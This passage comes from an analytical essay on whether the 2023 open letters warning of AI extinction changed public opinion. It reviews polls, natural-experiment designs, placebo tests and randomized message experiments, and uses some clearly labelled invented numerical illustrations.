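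Keeping the wording constant solves most of these problems if you only want to measure change, since a question that always reads 10 points too high still shows a rise of 5. But a warning could change how people understand "how concerned". If a letter convinces readers that extinction is a respectable worry, more of them may say they are concerned, even if their estimate of its probability stays the same.

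Pollsters can test wording by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. YouGov did this in its second poll of April 2023, which asked about the pause. Support was 57 percent with a bare question, 61 percent with one that described the letter and 60 percent with one that added the critics' case. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to matter little. But each version went to only about 333 people, so the test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 7.5 points. The version describing the letter repeated the wording YouGov had used on 3 April, when 69 percent supported a pause. The fall to 61 percent may have been because the letter's influence was already fading, or because the sample and the preceding questions were different. Elsey and Moss found 51 percent support with a description that mentioned only "some" technology leaders and gave the opposing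 view.

### Concern and salience

The Argument's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues. Only 6 percent chose AI, although 27 percent thought it likely to cause human extinction. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't choose AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who did both. Most of the voters who chose AI must therefore have had other reasons, perhaps worry about jobs.

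Other measures of salience are also low. When Elsey and Moss asked people in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 4 percent picked AI and 42 percent picked nuclear war. Asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72 percent said only a little or not at all. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) contrasts the fears in the Yahoo/YouGov poll with the same poll's finding that 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Using a product is consistent with wanting strict rules for its maker, but the finding suggests that the fear does not affect much of what people do from day to day.

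A warning can therefore succeed without changing the figures that news reports usually lead with. Suppose a resignation raises the share of voters who put AI in their top two issues from 6 to 9 percent, while the share who think extinction is likely stays at 27 percent. Politicians would probably notice that rise more than a few extra points of mild concern. It is also easier to detect, because chance errors are smaller for small percentages. With two polls of 1,100 people, a change near 6 percent needs to be only about 2.6 points after weighting to stand out from chance, compared with 5.3 points near 45 percent.

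AI may not stay a low priority for voters. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compares it with abortion. Polls had found that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that voters will make AI a priority only after a crisis. If they are right, concern that seems to have little effect today could suddenly matter after an accident. It would then be hard to tell whether earlier warnings had prepared people to react or whether the accident alone would have been enough.

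### Agreeing with a warning

Some pollsters show people the warning and ask what they think of it. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the CAIS statement came out, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. Rethink Priorities estimated that 59 percent of the public agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It also estimated that 58 percent supported the statement and 22 percent opposed it.

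These results show that the sentence did not repel most people. They don't show what effect it had, because we don't know how many people would have agreed without the publicity. Respondents also read the sentence as part of the question, so the 59 percent includes people who had never heard of it before and may never have thought of it again. Rethink Priorities cautions that people who agree with a general statement may not support specific policies.

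Disagreement is just as easy to misread. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* describes a follow-up survey that asked a new sample for their reasons. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said that other problems mattered more, 23.4 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent thought that AI was not a threat yet. Another 8.8 percent expected people to stay in control of AI, and only 2.9 percent dismissed the idea as science fiction. Many in the largest group objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Such a person might well support new safety rules, so it would be a mistake to count every disagreement as a loss of credibility. Rethink Priorities suggests that such comparisons might provoke a backlash, but says its data don't establish this. Testing it would require showing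 similar people a version without the comparison.

One question in the June poll works as a before-and-after measure for the CAIS statement, because Rethink Priorities had also asked about daily worry in April. The pause letter has no such baseline from the same pollster. The share who worried little or not at all fell from 72 percent to 68. Rethink Priorities estimated that a randomly chosen American from June would be more worried than one from April 52 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no change. So there was little immediate change in everyday worry. But the poll began only three days after the statement, and Hinton had left Google between the two polls, so even this small rise can't be attributed to the statement alone.

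## Separating one episode from events at the same time

Organizers who lack a baseline can arrange one before their next warning. They have less control over what else happens that month, and in spring 2023 a great deal happened:

| Date | Event | Days since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | −104 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 0 |
| 22 March | Printed date of the pause letter | 8 |
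| 29 March | The letter becomes news; the *TIME* op-ed appears | 15 |
| 3 April | YouGov's first poll on extinction | 20 |
| 12 April | The letter's organizers publish policy recommendations | 29 |
| 14 or 21 April | Poll of 2,444 adults on regulation and extinction | 31 or 38 |
| 1 May | Hinton explains why he left Google | 48 |
| 30 May | CAIS statement | 77 |
| 2–3 June | Poll of 2,407 adults on the CAIS statement | 80–81 |

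Measuring opinion after GPT-4's release but before the letter required a poll in the fifteen days between them, and none of the polls in the table was taken then.

The letter and the op-ed are too close together for any poll to separate their effects. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the letter at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, responded at 6:01 p.m. the same day and explained why he had not signed. Poll dates also need checking. Rethink Priorities dates its April poll to the 14th in the summary and the 21st in the methods description. Both dates fall between the letter and Hinton's announcement, so the discrepancy does not matter here.

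Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, distinguish *collateral* events, which an episode sets off, from *simultaneous* events, which happen at the same time. The op-ed is at least partly collateral, because it was a reply to the letter. The op-ed's mention at a White House press briefing, which a commenter on a repost of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* noticed, is also at least partly collateral. An analyst can count collateral events as part of the letter's effect, as long as nobody expects the next letter to set off the same ones.

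GPT-4's release is harder to separate from the letter than an event that only happened at the same time, because it helped to cause the letter. The Future of Life Institute cited two papers about GPT-4 as its evidence that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Muñoz and colleagues warn about this kind of timing, giving the example of a newspaper that holds back a scandal until publishing it will do the most damage.

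### Before and after

The simplest comparison subtracts one average from another:

effect = average after the episode − average before it

A change in the average after a warning measures the warning's effect only if the average would otherwise have stayed the same. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) has a baseline with the same questionnaire, which the American polls on extinction lack. Baumann, Urman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in January and February 2022, and about 1,500 more in July and August 2023, about using AI in decisions such as medical diagnosis and hiring. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and support for leaving the decision entirely to humans rose from 18 to 26 percent.

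Those changes are probably real, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and every warning in the table appeared in the seventeen months between the two waves. Baumann and colleagues link the fall in acceptance to the boom in generative AI as a whole, and say that their study does not clarify the mechanism. Even if Elsey and Moss had used the exact wording of Monmouth's January question on regulation, the rise to 70 percent would have combined the effects of GPT-4 and the letter.

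*Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) made a before-and-after comparison for the confounder, the release of GPT-4. It classified posts about AI on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that the share of neutral posts fell significantly after the release. This comparison is no more reliable than the others, but it suggests that GPT-4 was polarizing people who had probably paid little attention to an American open letter.

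### Interrupted time series

With many readings instead of two, an analyst can estimate the trend before an episode and check whether the later readings depart from it. This is an *interrupted time series*:

Yₜ = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·Dₜ + *d*·(*t* − *t*₀)·Dₜ + error

Here Yₜ is the outcome at time *t*, the episode happens at *t*₀, and Dₜ is 0 before the episode and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, *c* is the sudden change in level, and *d* is the change in slope. This assumes that the old trend would have continued without the episode.

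Suppose that someone had polled Americans every week in spring 2023 and got these invented results:

| | Before GPT-4 | | | Between GPT-4 and the letter | | After the letter | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Concerned | 40% | 40% | 40% | 42% | 44% | 46% | 48% |

An analyst who ignores GPT-4 and extends the flat line from the first three weeks will credit the letter with raising concern by 6 points in week 6 and 8 in week 7. A second analyst, who thinks GPT-4's effect on opinion had stopped growing by week 5, expects concern to stay at 44 percent and so credits the letter with 2 points and then 4. A third extends the rise of 2 points a week that began with GPT-4, which predicts the actual figures of 46 and 48 percent, and concludes that the letter had no effect.

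All three have used the method correctly. They disagree about how long a product release keeps changing opinion, and bigger samples would not settle that. A longer gap between the release and the letter would help, because the analyst could see whether the first rise had leveled off. The CAIS statement is a somewhat better candidate because it came eleven weeks after GPT-4, though only 29 days after Hinton's announcement.

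Polls on extinction are too sparse for this design, but web search data are not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. This flat series is easier to interpret than a rising one, because GPT-4 could have hidden an effect of the letter only by reducing searches in the same weeks, which seems unlikely. So the letters probably did not cause a large and lasting rise in searches, though this does not show whether they changed opinion.

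### One survey that happens to straddle the news

Sometimes a survey is already under way when something happens. Researchers can then compare the people who answered before with those who answered after:

effect = average of later respondents − average of earlier respondents

Two assumptions have to hold. *Ignorability* means that someone's interview date is unrelated to how they would answer, so the people interviewed before and after the event are alike apart from the event. *Excludability* means that the date affects their answers only through the event.

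Muñoz and colleagues demonstrate the design with the attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* on 7 January 2015. Interviewers for the European Social Survey worked in France from October 2014 to March 2015. People interviewed after the attack rated their satisfaction with the government 0.88 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people interviewed before it. But the later respondents were also younger, more educated, harder to reach and less likely to have voted for the governing party, because interviewers first reach the people who are usually at home. The researchers therefore kept only the interviews within twenty days of the attack and reweighted them so the two groups resembled each other. The estimate rose to 1.07, but the sample shrank from 1,867 people to about 300.

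This design would suit the pause letter, because most of the public did not see it coming, but YouGov and Rethink Priorities began their polls that spring after the letter was out. A window starting on 9 March, twenty days before the letter, would also include people interviewed before GPT-4 was released. The analyst would have to discard everyone interviewed before 15 March, and might still find that GPT-4's influence was growing during the remaining two weeks. If concern rises steadily for any reason, later respondents will be more worried than earlier ones, whatever date the analyst uses to divide them. With 300 interviews on each side and results near 45 percent, the difference also has to exceed about 8 points to stand out from chance.

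The design also gives more false alarms than its users usually admit. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports more than 45 million tests on surveys from 40 countries, using dates on which no relevant event had occurred. Standard methods found a "significant" effect in more than 10 percent of these tests, when they should do so in only about 5 percent. The main reasons were trends in opinion and changes in who was answering as fieldwork went on. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference* points out that if interviewers finish one region before they start the next, people interviewed before and after even a completely unexpected event may live in different regions. Muñoz and colleagues warn that the news can also change who agrees to be interviewed. After a famous letter about AI, for example, people who worry about AI may be more willing to take a survey on it.

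Many later respondents will not have heard of the letter at all. The comparison then measures the average effect on everyone, reached or not. To get the effect on those it reached, divide by their share:

effect on people reached = overall difference / share reached

If the letter raised concern by 2 points overall and a quarter of people had heard of it, its average effect on those people was 8 points, provided that it affected no one else. It might have affected others, since a person can pick up a worry from a friend without learning where it came from.

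An organization that chooses when to publish its warning could avoid most of these problems by commissioning a survey that assigns each respondent a random interview day over several weeks, and publishing the warning midway through. It still couldn't prevent an AI company from releasing something the same week.

### Comparing groups with unequal exposure

Another approach is to compare groups that GPT-4 affected about equally but the pause letter affected unequally. *Difference-in-differences* subtracts the change in the group less exposed to the letter from the change in the more exposed group. In an invented example, newspapers in Country A covered the letter heavily, while newspapers in Country B hardly mentioned it.

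| Share concerned | Mid-March | Late April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 48% | +8 |
| Country B | 35% | 39% | +4 |

effect = (48 − 40) − (39 − 35) = 4 points

The 4-point rise in B is an estimate of how much GPT-4 and everything else would have raised concern in A. The two countries can start at different levels, but they must have *parallel trends*, meaning that concern would have changed by the same amount in both without the letter.

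Now suppose that A's newspapers covered the letter heavily because many of their readers already used ChatGPT, while few people in B did. GPT-4 would then have affected concern more in A. If it would have raised concern there by 7 points without the letter, the letter added 1 point instead of 4. If it would have raised concern by 10 points, the letter lowered it by 2. The four percentages in the table are the same in every case, so we can't tell from them which is true.

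The letter may also have reached B. People in B could have read about it on social media, and the Future of Life Institute offers it in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese as well as English. Such an effect on the comparison group is called *spillover*. Suppose that trends were parallel after all, but that the letter raised concern in B by 2 of the 4 points. GPT-4 and everything else then accounts for 2 points in each country, and the letter's effect in A was 6 points, more than the estimate. Both problems appear in one equation:

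estimate = (letter's effect in A − letter's effect in B) + (other effects in A − other effects in B)

The estimate equals the letter's effect in A only if the letter did nothing in B and the second bracket is zero. (The two errors could also cancel, but nobody should count on that.)

Analysts usually support the assumption of parallel trends by showing that the two groups moved together earlier. Data from 2021 would be weak support here, because people had no GPT-4 to react to then. The release of ChatGPT is a better test, because no letter was involved. If concern rose more in A than in B in December 2022, it would probably have done so again in March 2023 even without the letter.

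Comparing audiences within a country helps separate a warning's effect from the effects of product releases, since those audiences get the same products on the same day. Baumann and colleagues found that acceptance of AI shifted differently in Switzerland's language regions. They suggest that differences in how the media presented AI explain part of this, but they did not measure what each region's media had said. A follow-up study should count stories about the letters separately from stories about chatbots. Comparing people who follow the news with people who don't is less promising, because the news also covered GPT-4.

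Third, the analyst can compare topics. GPT-4 might raise all worries about AI, whereas the letter should mostly raise the ones it mentions. Job losses would be a poor comparison topic because the letter includes the question "Should we automate away all the jobs". Student cheating with chatbots would be a better one because the letter doesn't mention it. The analyst still has to assume that GPT-4 alone would have raised worry about cheating and worry about extinction by the same amount, and there is no obvious reason it would.

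### Synthetic control and chance exposure

When no single country makes a good comparison, a mixture might. *Synthetic control* gives each unexposed country a weight, chosen so that the weighted average matches the exposed country's path before the episode:

effect at time *t* = Y(exposed country, *t*) − Σ *w*ⱼ·Y(country *j*, *t*)

The comparison countries' weights are at least zero and add up to 1. Suppose that three readings before the letter put concern at 40, 42 and 44 percent in the exposed country, 30, 32 and 34 percent in one comparison country, and 50, 52 and 54 percent in another. An equally weighted average of the two comparison countries matches the exposed country exactly. If the next readings are 50 percent in the exposed country and 37 and 57 percent in the others, the average is 47 percent, so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points.

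The method needs answers to the same survey questions over a long period in many countries, because a mixture of countries can match two or three results by luck. It also needs countries that GPT-4 reached but the letter did not, which are hard to find because the letter made the news worldwide. Building the mixture from other public worries, such as climate change or nuclear war, would not solve this problem. Neither the letter nor GPT-4 would affect those worries much, so the analyst would attribute GPT-4's effect on worry about AI to the letter.

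Chance sometimes decides who receives a message. Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, in *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, describe a study by Peisakhin and Rozenas of Russian television in Ukraine before the 2014 election. Transmitters in Russia reached some Ukrainian precincts better than others, and precincts with a stronger signal for Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties. Signal strength depends largely on terrain and distance rather than on politics, so it comes closer to chance than a viewer's choice of channel. (Rain plays a similar part in studies of protests, because it keeps some crowds small.)

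A local disaster might have pushed the pause letter off the front page in some towns, so that chance partly determined who heard of it. Researchers could then estimate the letter's effect by dividing the difference in concern between the two groups of towns by the difference in exposure. If 30 percent of people heard of the letter in towns where it made the front page and 20 percent did in the others, and 45.5 and 45 percent were concerned, the average effect on people who heard of it because of the front page would be 0.5 / 0.10 = 5 points. But a pollster would need about 155,000 people in each group of towns to detect that half-point gap reliably. This method therefore works best with outcomes recorded for everyone, such as votes, and there is no such record of what people thought about AI in April 2023.

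### Placebo tests

Each design depends on an assumption that nobody can check directly, so researchers use a *placebo test*, in which they repeat the analysis where the episode should have had no effect. If they find an apparent effect there, it suggests the assumption is false. In the Ukrainian case, places near the Russian border might have voted for pro-Russian parties anyway. Peisakhin and Rozenas therefore tested the signal for Russian sports channels, which carried no political news, and found that it did not predict support for pro-Russian parties. They also found no relationship between the news signal and support for Russia among people with satellite dishes, who did not depend on the transmitters.

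To test the pause letter's effect with a false date, an analyst can take only people interviewed between 15 and 28 March, pretend that the letter came out on the 22nd, and compare answers from before and after that date. If the later group is more worried, concern was already rising, and the letter may not have caused the rise on the 29th. Another test uses a placebo outcome, a question whose answers the letter should not affect but a confounder would. Worry about students who cheat with chatbots is a good choice. If it jumped on 29 March as much as worry about extinction did, something other than the letter's argument was probably responsible. The letter could still have contributed, though, because it may have prompted newspapers to write more about every problem with AI. An analyst can also repeat the comparison with the same dates in 2022.

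How much a passed test should reassure anyone depends on its power to detect a real violation. Eggers and colleagues work this out with Bayes' rule. For one test that finds nothing wrong,

odds that the assumptions hold, after = odds before × (1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − power)

With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, passing a placebo test multiplies the odds that the comparison is unbiased by 0.95 / 0.20, or almost five. With a power of 20 percent, which is realistic for two ordinary polls and a small change, it multiplies them by about 1.2, so the researcher learns almost nothing. Eggers and colleagues say researchers tend to present passed tests as validation even when the power was very low. Many researchers do not run the tests at all. Of the 44 published survey-event studies that Muñoz and colleagues reviewed, 13 tried a placebo outcome and 6 tried a placebo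 date.

A placebo date can also give a wrong result when people know about the episode in advance. According to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), the organizers of the pause letter had collected signatures from hundreds of experts weeks before it was published. This *anticipation* matters a lot in a survey of AI researchers, though hardly at all in a poll of the public. By 28 March, many researchers had read the letter, argued about it with colleagues and decided whether to sign, so using a survey from that day as the baseline would probably make the letter's effect look too small. A survey from before the recruiting began would avoid this problem, but it would probably also come from before GPT-4, so the comparison would mix the letter's effect with GPT-4's.

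### Visible capabilities or public statements

The view that products, rather than letters, changed minds in 2023 rests partly on timing. The pause letter's notes cite books and papers from 2016 to 2022 that warned about uncontrollable AI, and none of them had set off a comparable debate. The difference by March 2023 was that anyone could open ChatGPT and see what it did. On this view, officials responded to that demonstration, and the letters were wrongly credited with influencing them.

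Comparison with the earlier warnings helps show roughly what statements achieve without a striking product, but not what a statement adds once the product exists, and the effect may depend on having both. The earlier warnings also differed from the pause letter in other ways. For example, a book by one author lacks the letter's thousand signatures.

Defenders of the letters reply that people can draw different conclusions from the same product. A person who sees a chatbot write a decent essay could conclude that homework is obsolete, that office work will get easier or that humanity is in danger. Through the letters, people learned which conclusion some experts had drawn. That could have had an effect in two ways, by informing politicians who had not known that so many experts were worried, or by making it safer for experts to say publicly what they already thought. The signatories whom Struckman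 and Kupiec interviewed hoped for something like this. Most wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed.

If the reply is right, ChatGPT alone should have drawn attention without causing much alarm. Research on social media partly supports this. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter (2023)* found that awareness of AI reached a three-year high after ChatGPT's release, but overall sentiment did not shift significantly. Illustrators were an exception, but their main complaint was that companies had trained models on their artwork without consent, which has little to do with losing control of AI. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes earlier research on Twitter that found mostly positive or neutral reactions in the months after the release.

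Other findings fit the reply less well. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines in which ChatGPT's launch made coverage both more frequent and more negative. One of the Twitter studies that *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* summarizes found that negative sentiment declined over time, which would be surprising if the letters had made people afraid. However, tweets about ChatGPT are mostly about using it, and people can enjoy a chatbot while worrying about its successors.

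The Swiss survey suggests that AI products, rather than the open letters, caused the distrust, at least the everyday kind. Baumann and colleagues told respondents that "AI" meant existing software such as Siri or self-driving cars, and discouraged them from thinking of science fiction, but acceptance still fell. They suspect the cause was news stories about chatbots that made things up or showed bias, which did not depend on an open letter. The letters also brought publicity to their critics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that nearly all of these critics complained that the letters neglected the problems AI was already causing. People who followed the debate heard both interpretations of ChatGPT, and either could have made them warier.

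So the products probably explain most of the new attention and much of the everyday distrust. It is much less clear whether they also explain the fear of extinction, because most of these studies did not measure it. YouGov asked about it, but only after the letter was out. Polls in February 2023 and on 28 March would have shown how much of that fear ChatGPT and GPT-4 had caused by themselves.

### Which claims about 2023 hold up

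Attention to AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release and before the open letters of spring 2023, so the letters cannot have started the rise. Swiss acceptance of AI in important decisions fell between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. Neither the pause letter nor the CAIS statement probably caused a lasting surge in searches about extinction.

No poll shows whether the pause letter raised public concern about extinction, or by how much. Nobody collected the data needed to tell, and statistical methods can't replace it.

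The effect of the CAIS statement is slightly easier to isolate, because Rethink Priorities had a baseline for everyday worry and found only a small change. Only a reassuring event at the same time could have hidden a large immediate effect, and there was no obvious one. The statement could still have had an effect of a few points, or one that took longer than three days to develop.

Claims about companies are the hardest to test with these designs. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that it gave companies a way to justify being cautious. He thought they had slowed down, but added that "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster". There are only a few leading companies and all of them knew about the letter, so researchers have no unexposed group to compare them with. The claim that the letters put extinction on the British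 government's agenda also lacks a comparison group because it concerns a single government, so the evidence has to come from what its officials wrote and said at the time.

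## Testing messages in experiments

In a *randomized experiment*, a researcher can control who reads a warning such as the pause letter, whereas the Future of Life Institute could not control who heard about it. A computer randomly assigns some participants to read the warning and others to read nothing or something unrelated, and then everyone answers the same questions. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers.

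Both groups have lived through ChatGPT, GPT-4 and every earlier warning, so the effects of those events cancel out when one group's results are subtracted from the other's. Unmeasured differences, such as how anxious people are by temperament, cancel out too, because a coin flip is equally likely to put an anxious person in either group. The groups will still differ a little by chance, as two polls do.

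An experiment measures a warning's effect on people whom a researcher has asked to read it, usually within minutes of reading. It doesn't measure how many people would have read it otherwise, what they would think a month later, or how journalists and politicians would react, so it can't show on its own whether the warning helped overall. A test of the pause letter today would probably also find a smaller effect than the letter had when it was published, because many people in both the treatment and control groups already know its argument.

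### Extinction and other worries

Critics of the 2023 letters complained that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants saw five headlines with opening lines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

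The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The first two rows use a scale from 1 to 5, and the others use a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rating | First test | Repeat, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurs | −0.42 | +0.11 |

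Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they also applied a stricter standard. Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second met it. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed it, and did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 new people. Someone who saw only the earlier experiment could reasonably have cited the fall as evidence of distraction.

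The headlines therefore made people more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and probably did not make them less worried about present harms. Institutions could still be distracted from those harms. An editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story off it, whereas a participant can raise one rating without lowering another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

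### Tests of real articles

Yudkowsky's op-ed in *TIME* is one of the few pieces of advocacy that researchers tested within weeks of publication. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of existential risks, had already run a similar study in December 2022. Its paper *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* describes how 500 Americans and Dutch people were shown articles and videos, with 50 people for each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The group's *AI X-risk in the News* covers a second round in April 2023, which tested seven items on 350 Americans. The op-ed produced the largest rise in the estimate, 11 percentage points, and its readers' concern rose by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

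The same round asked whether AI labs should pause for six months. The share answering "yes" rose from 24 to 39 percent on average, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. The 24 percent is not directly comparable with the 57 to 69 percent YouGov found that month, because the Observatory also offered "maybe", and 61 percent chose "yes" or "maybe" before reading anything.

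None of these studies had a control group. Everyone answered questions, read or watched something, and answered again. A company is unlikely to release a product in the middle of a survey, so the confounders of spring 2023 matter little here. But someone who sees the same question again after an alarming article can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and may give it to be helpful, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. A control group that read about gardening instead would have shown how much answers change when people are asked twice. Even with random assignment, though, the demand effect could remain, because only people who read the warning would know how it was meant to affect them.

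The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more, because items from *The Economist* and CNN generally did better than items from Fox News. But with only 50 people per item, the ranking may be mostly luck. If the changes in people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, two items would have to differ by about 8 points to be distinguishable from chance, and the largest gap was about 7.

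The studies provide a rare baseline from before the pause letter. Before showing participants anything, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted those who named AI, robots or computers. The share was 6.9 percent in December 2022 and 12.3 percent in April 2023. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise, but only the first sample included Dutch people, and GPT-4, the letter and the op-ed all came out between the two surveys. The Observatory attributes the rise to news coverage of ChatGPT.

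In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterward, the 97 people who passed a reading test had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given what they had just read. The questions on control and testing differed before and after, which may partly explain those two results. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable. Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so they could have compared this group with the 718 people who read neutral explanations of AI, but they reported only how the group's own answers changed.

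The loss of confidence in testing could help a campaign for mandatory safety tests if readers respond by wanting stricter tests, or hurt the campaign if they decide that tests are pointless.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about AI catastrophe, or no article. The fearful article raised the share who gave extinction risk the highest rating from 2 percent to 9 percent, and it increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, though the difference could be chance.

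Readers also found the fearful article less credible. This is a small sign that one text can mobilize people but lose some credibility, although people can doubt an article without losing trust in everyone who warns about AI. The experiment used only one article for each tone, so something other than tone may explain the differences. Johanna also concludes that fear itself caused much of the effect, but that is less certain than the effects of the articles because the computer assigned which article people read but not how afraid they felt. People who felt afraid while reading may already have been more worried about AI. Johanna admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

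### Which message people prefer

Trippenbach and colleagues base part of their case for campaigns about jobs and children on a different kind of test. In October 2025, they wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children did almost as well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

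This method, *maximum difference scaling*, is good at ranking messages because respondents can't call all of them important. But some message always comes last, however good it is. If 2 percent of people would sign a petition after seeing no message, 5 percent after a message about extinction and 6 percent after one about jobs, the extinction message would rank below the jobs message and still more than double the signatures. If the figures were 2, 1 and 3 percent instead, the extinction message would reduce signatures, but the ranking would be the same. The survey had no comparison group that saw no message, and it didn't give people a petition to sign.

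Each theme's average also depends heavily on individual sentences. The mental health average fell mainly because of one line about an AI therapist that had made somebody "doubt what's even real anymore". A better line about extinction might have raised that theme's average.

The randomized experiments are some evidence against the idea that people dismiss warnings of extinction, because belief in the danger rose among those who read them. But Trippenbach and colleagues expect the dismissal to come after the first shock, and the experiments stopped measuring before then. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that reminders of death work this way with AI. A good test would assign people to a message about jobs, a message about extinction or no message, then offer them a real petition a week later and count the signatures. The extinction message could produce more signatures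 than no message but fewer than the jobs message.

### An audience that chose to come

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The event included audience questions and a conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Attendees could answer an anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change theirs.

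| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing about it before.)

These people differed from the public before Soares spoke. Their median estimate was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who come to hear an author may be unusually open to the argument, or may already be too worried to become much more so. About 180 people attended, so the matched answers cover only about half the audience. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some of them may have left unimpressed.

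With no control group, the survey can't separate the argument's effect from the demand effect, the pressure to give the answer the speaker seems to want. That pressure is probably strong just after a speaker has asked a room to take a danger seriously. Kestin and Soares mention it and note that anonymity reduces it. They also had an interest in the result, since one was the speaker and the other the moderator. They calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if upward moves were more common than downward ones as if the two were equally common. This nearly rules out chance as the explanation for the rise, but it doesn't rule out a demand effect, which would produce the same ratio.

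The difference between newcomers and experts is the most useful result, because a wish to please might have affected everyone about equally. But the expert figure comes from two people who changed their answers, and Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. When more people want seats than the hall can hold, the organizers could run a fairer test by handing out tickets by lottery and surveying everyone who applied, winners and losers, a month later.

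### How long the effect lasts

The studies of extinction warnings measured opinion in the same session as the warning, so evidence about how effects fade has to come from studies of other topics. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five published op-eds or none. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on issues such as a flat tax and veterans' health care. According to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrected the counts, the two samples were 3,571 online workers and 2,181 professionals in politics, the media and finance.

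Among the online workers, the op-eds raised agreement with the author by about 20 percentage points, from 50 to 70 percent. Among the professionals, the rise was about 12 points. Ten days later, roughly half of the effect on the online workers remained, and it barely shrank between then and day 30. For example, the Cato Institute reports that the op-ed about veterans had an effect of 28 points at first and 14 after a month. (Two of the three researchers worked at Cato, a libertarian think tank that paid the online participants and whose scholars wrote most of the op-eds.)

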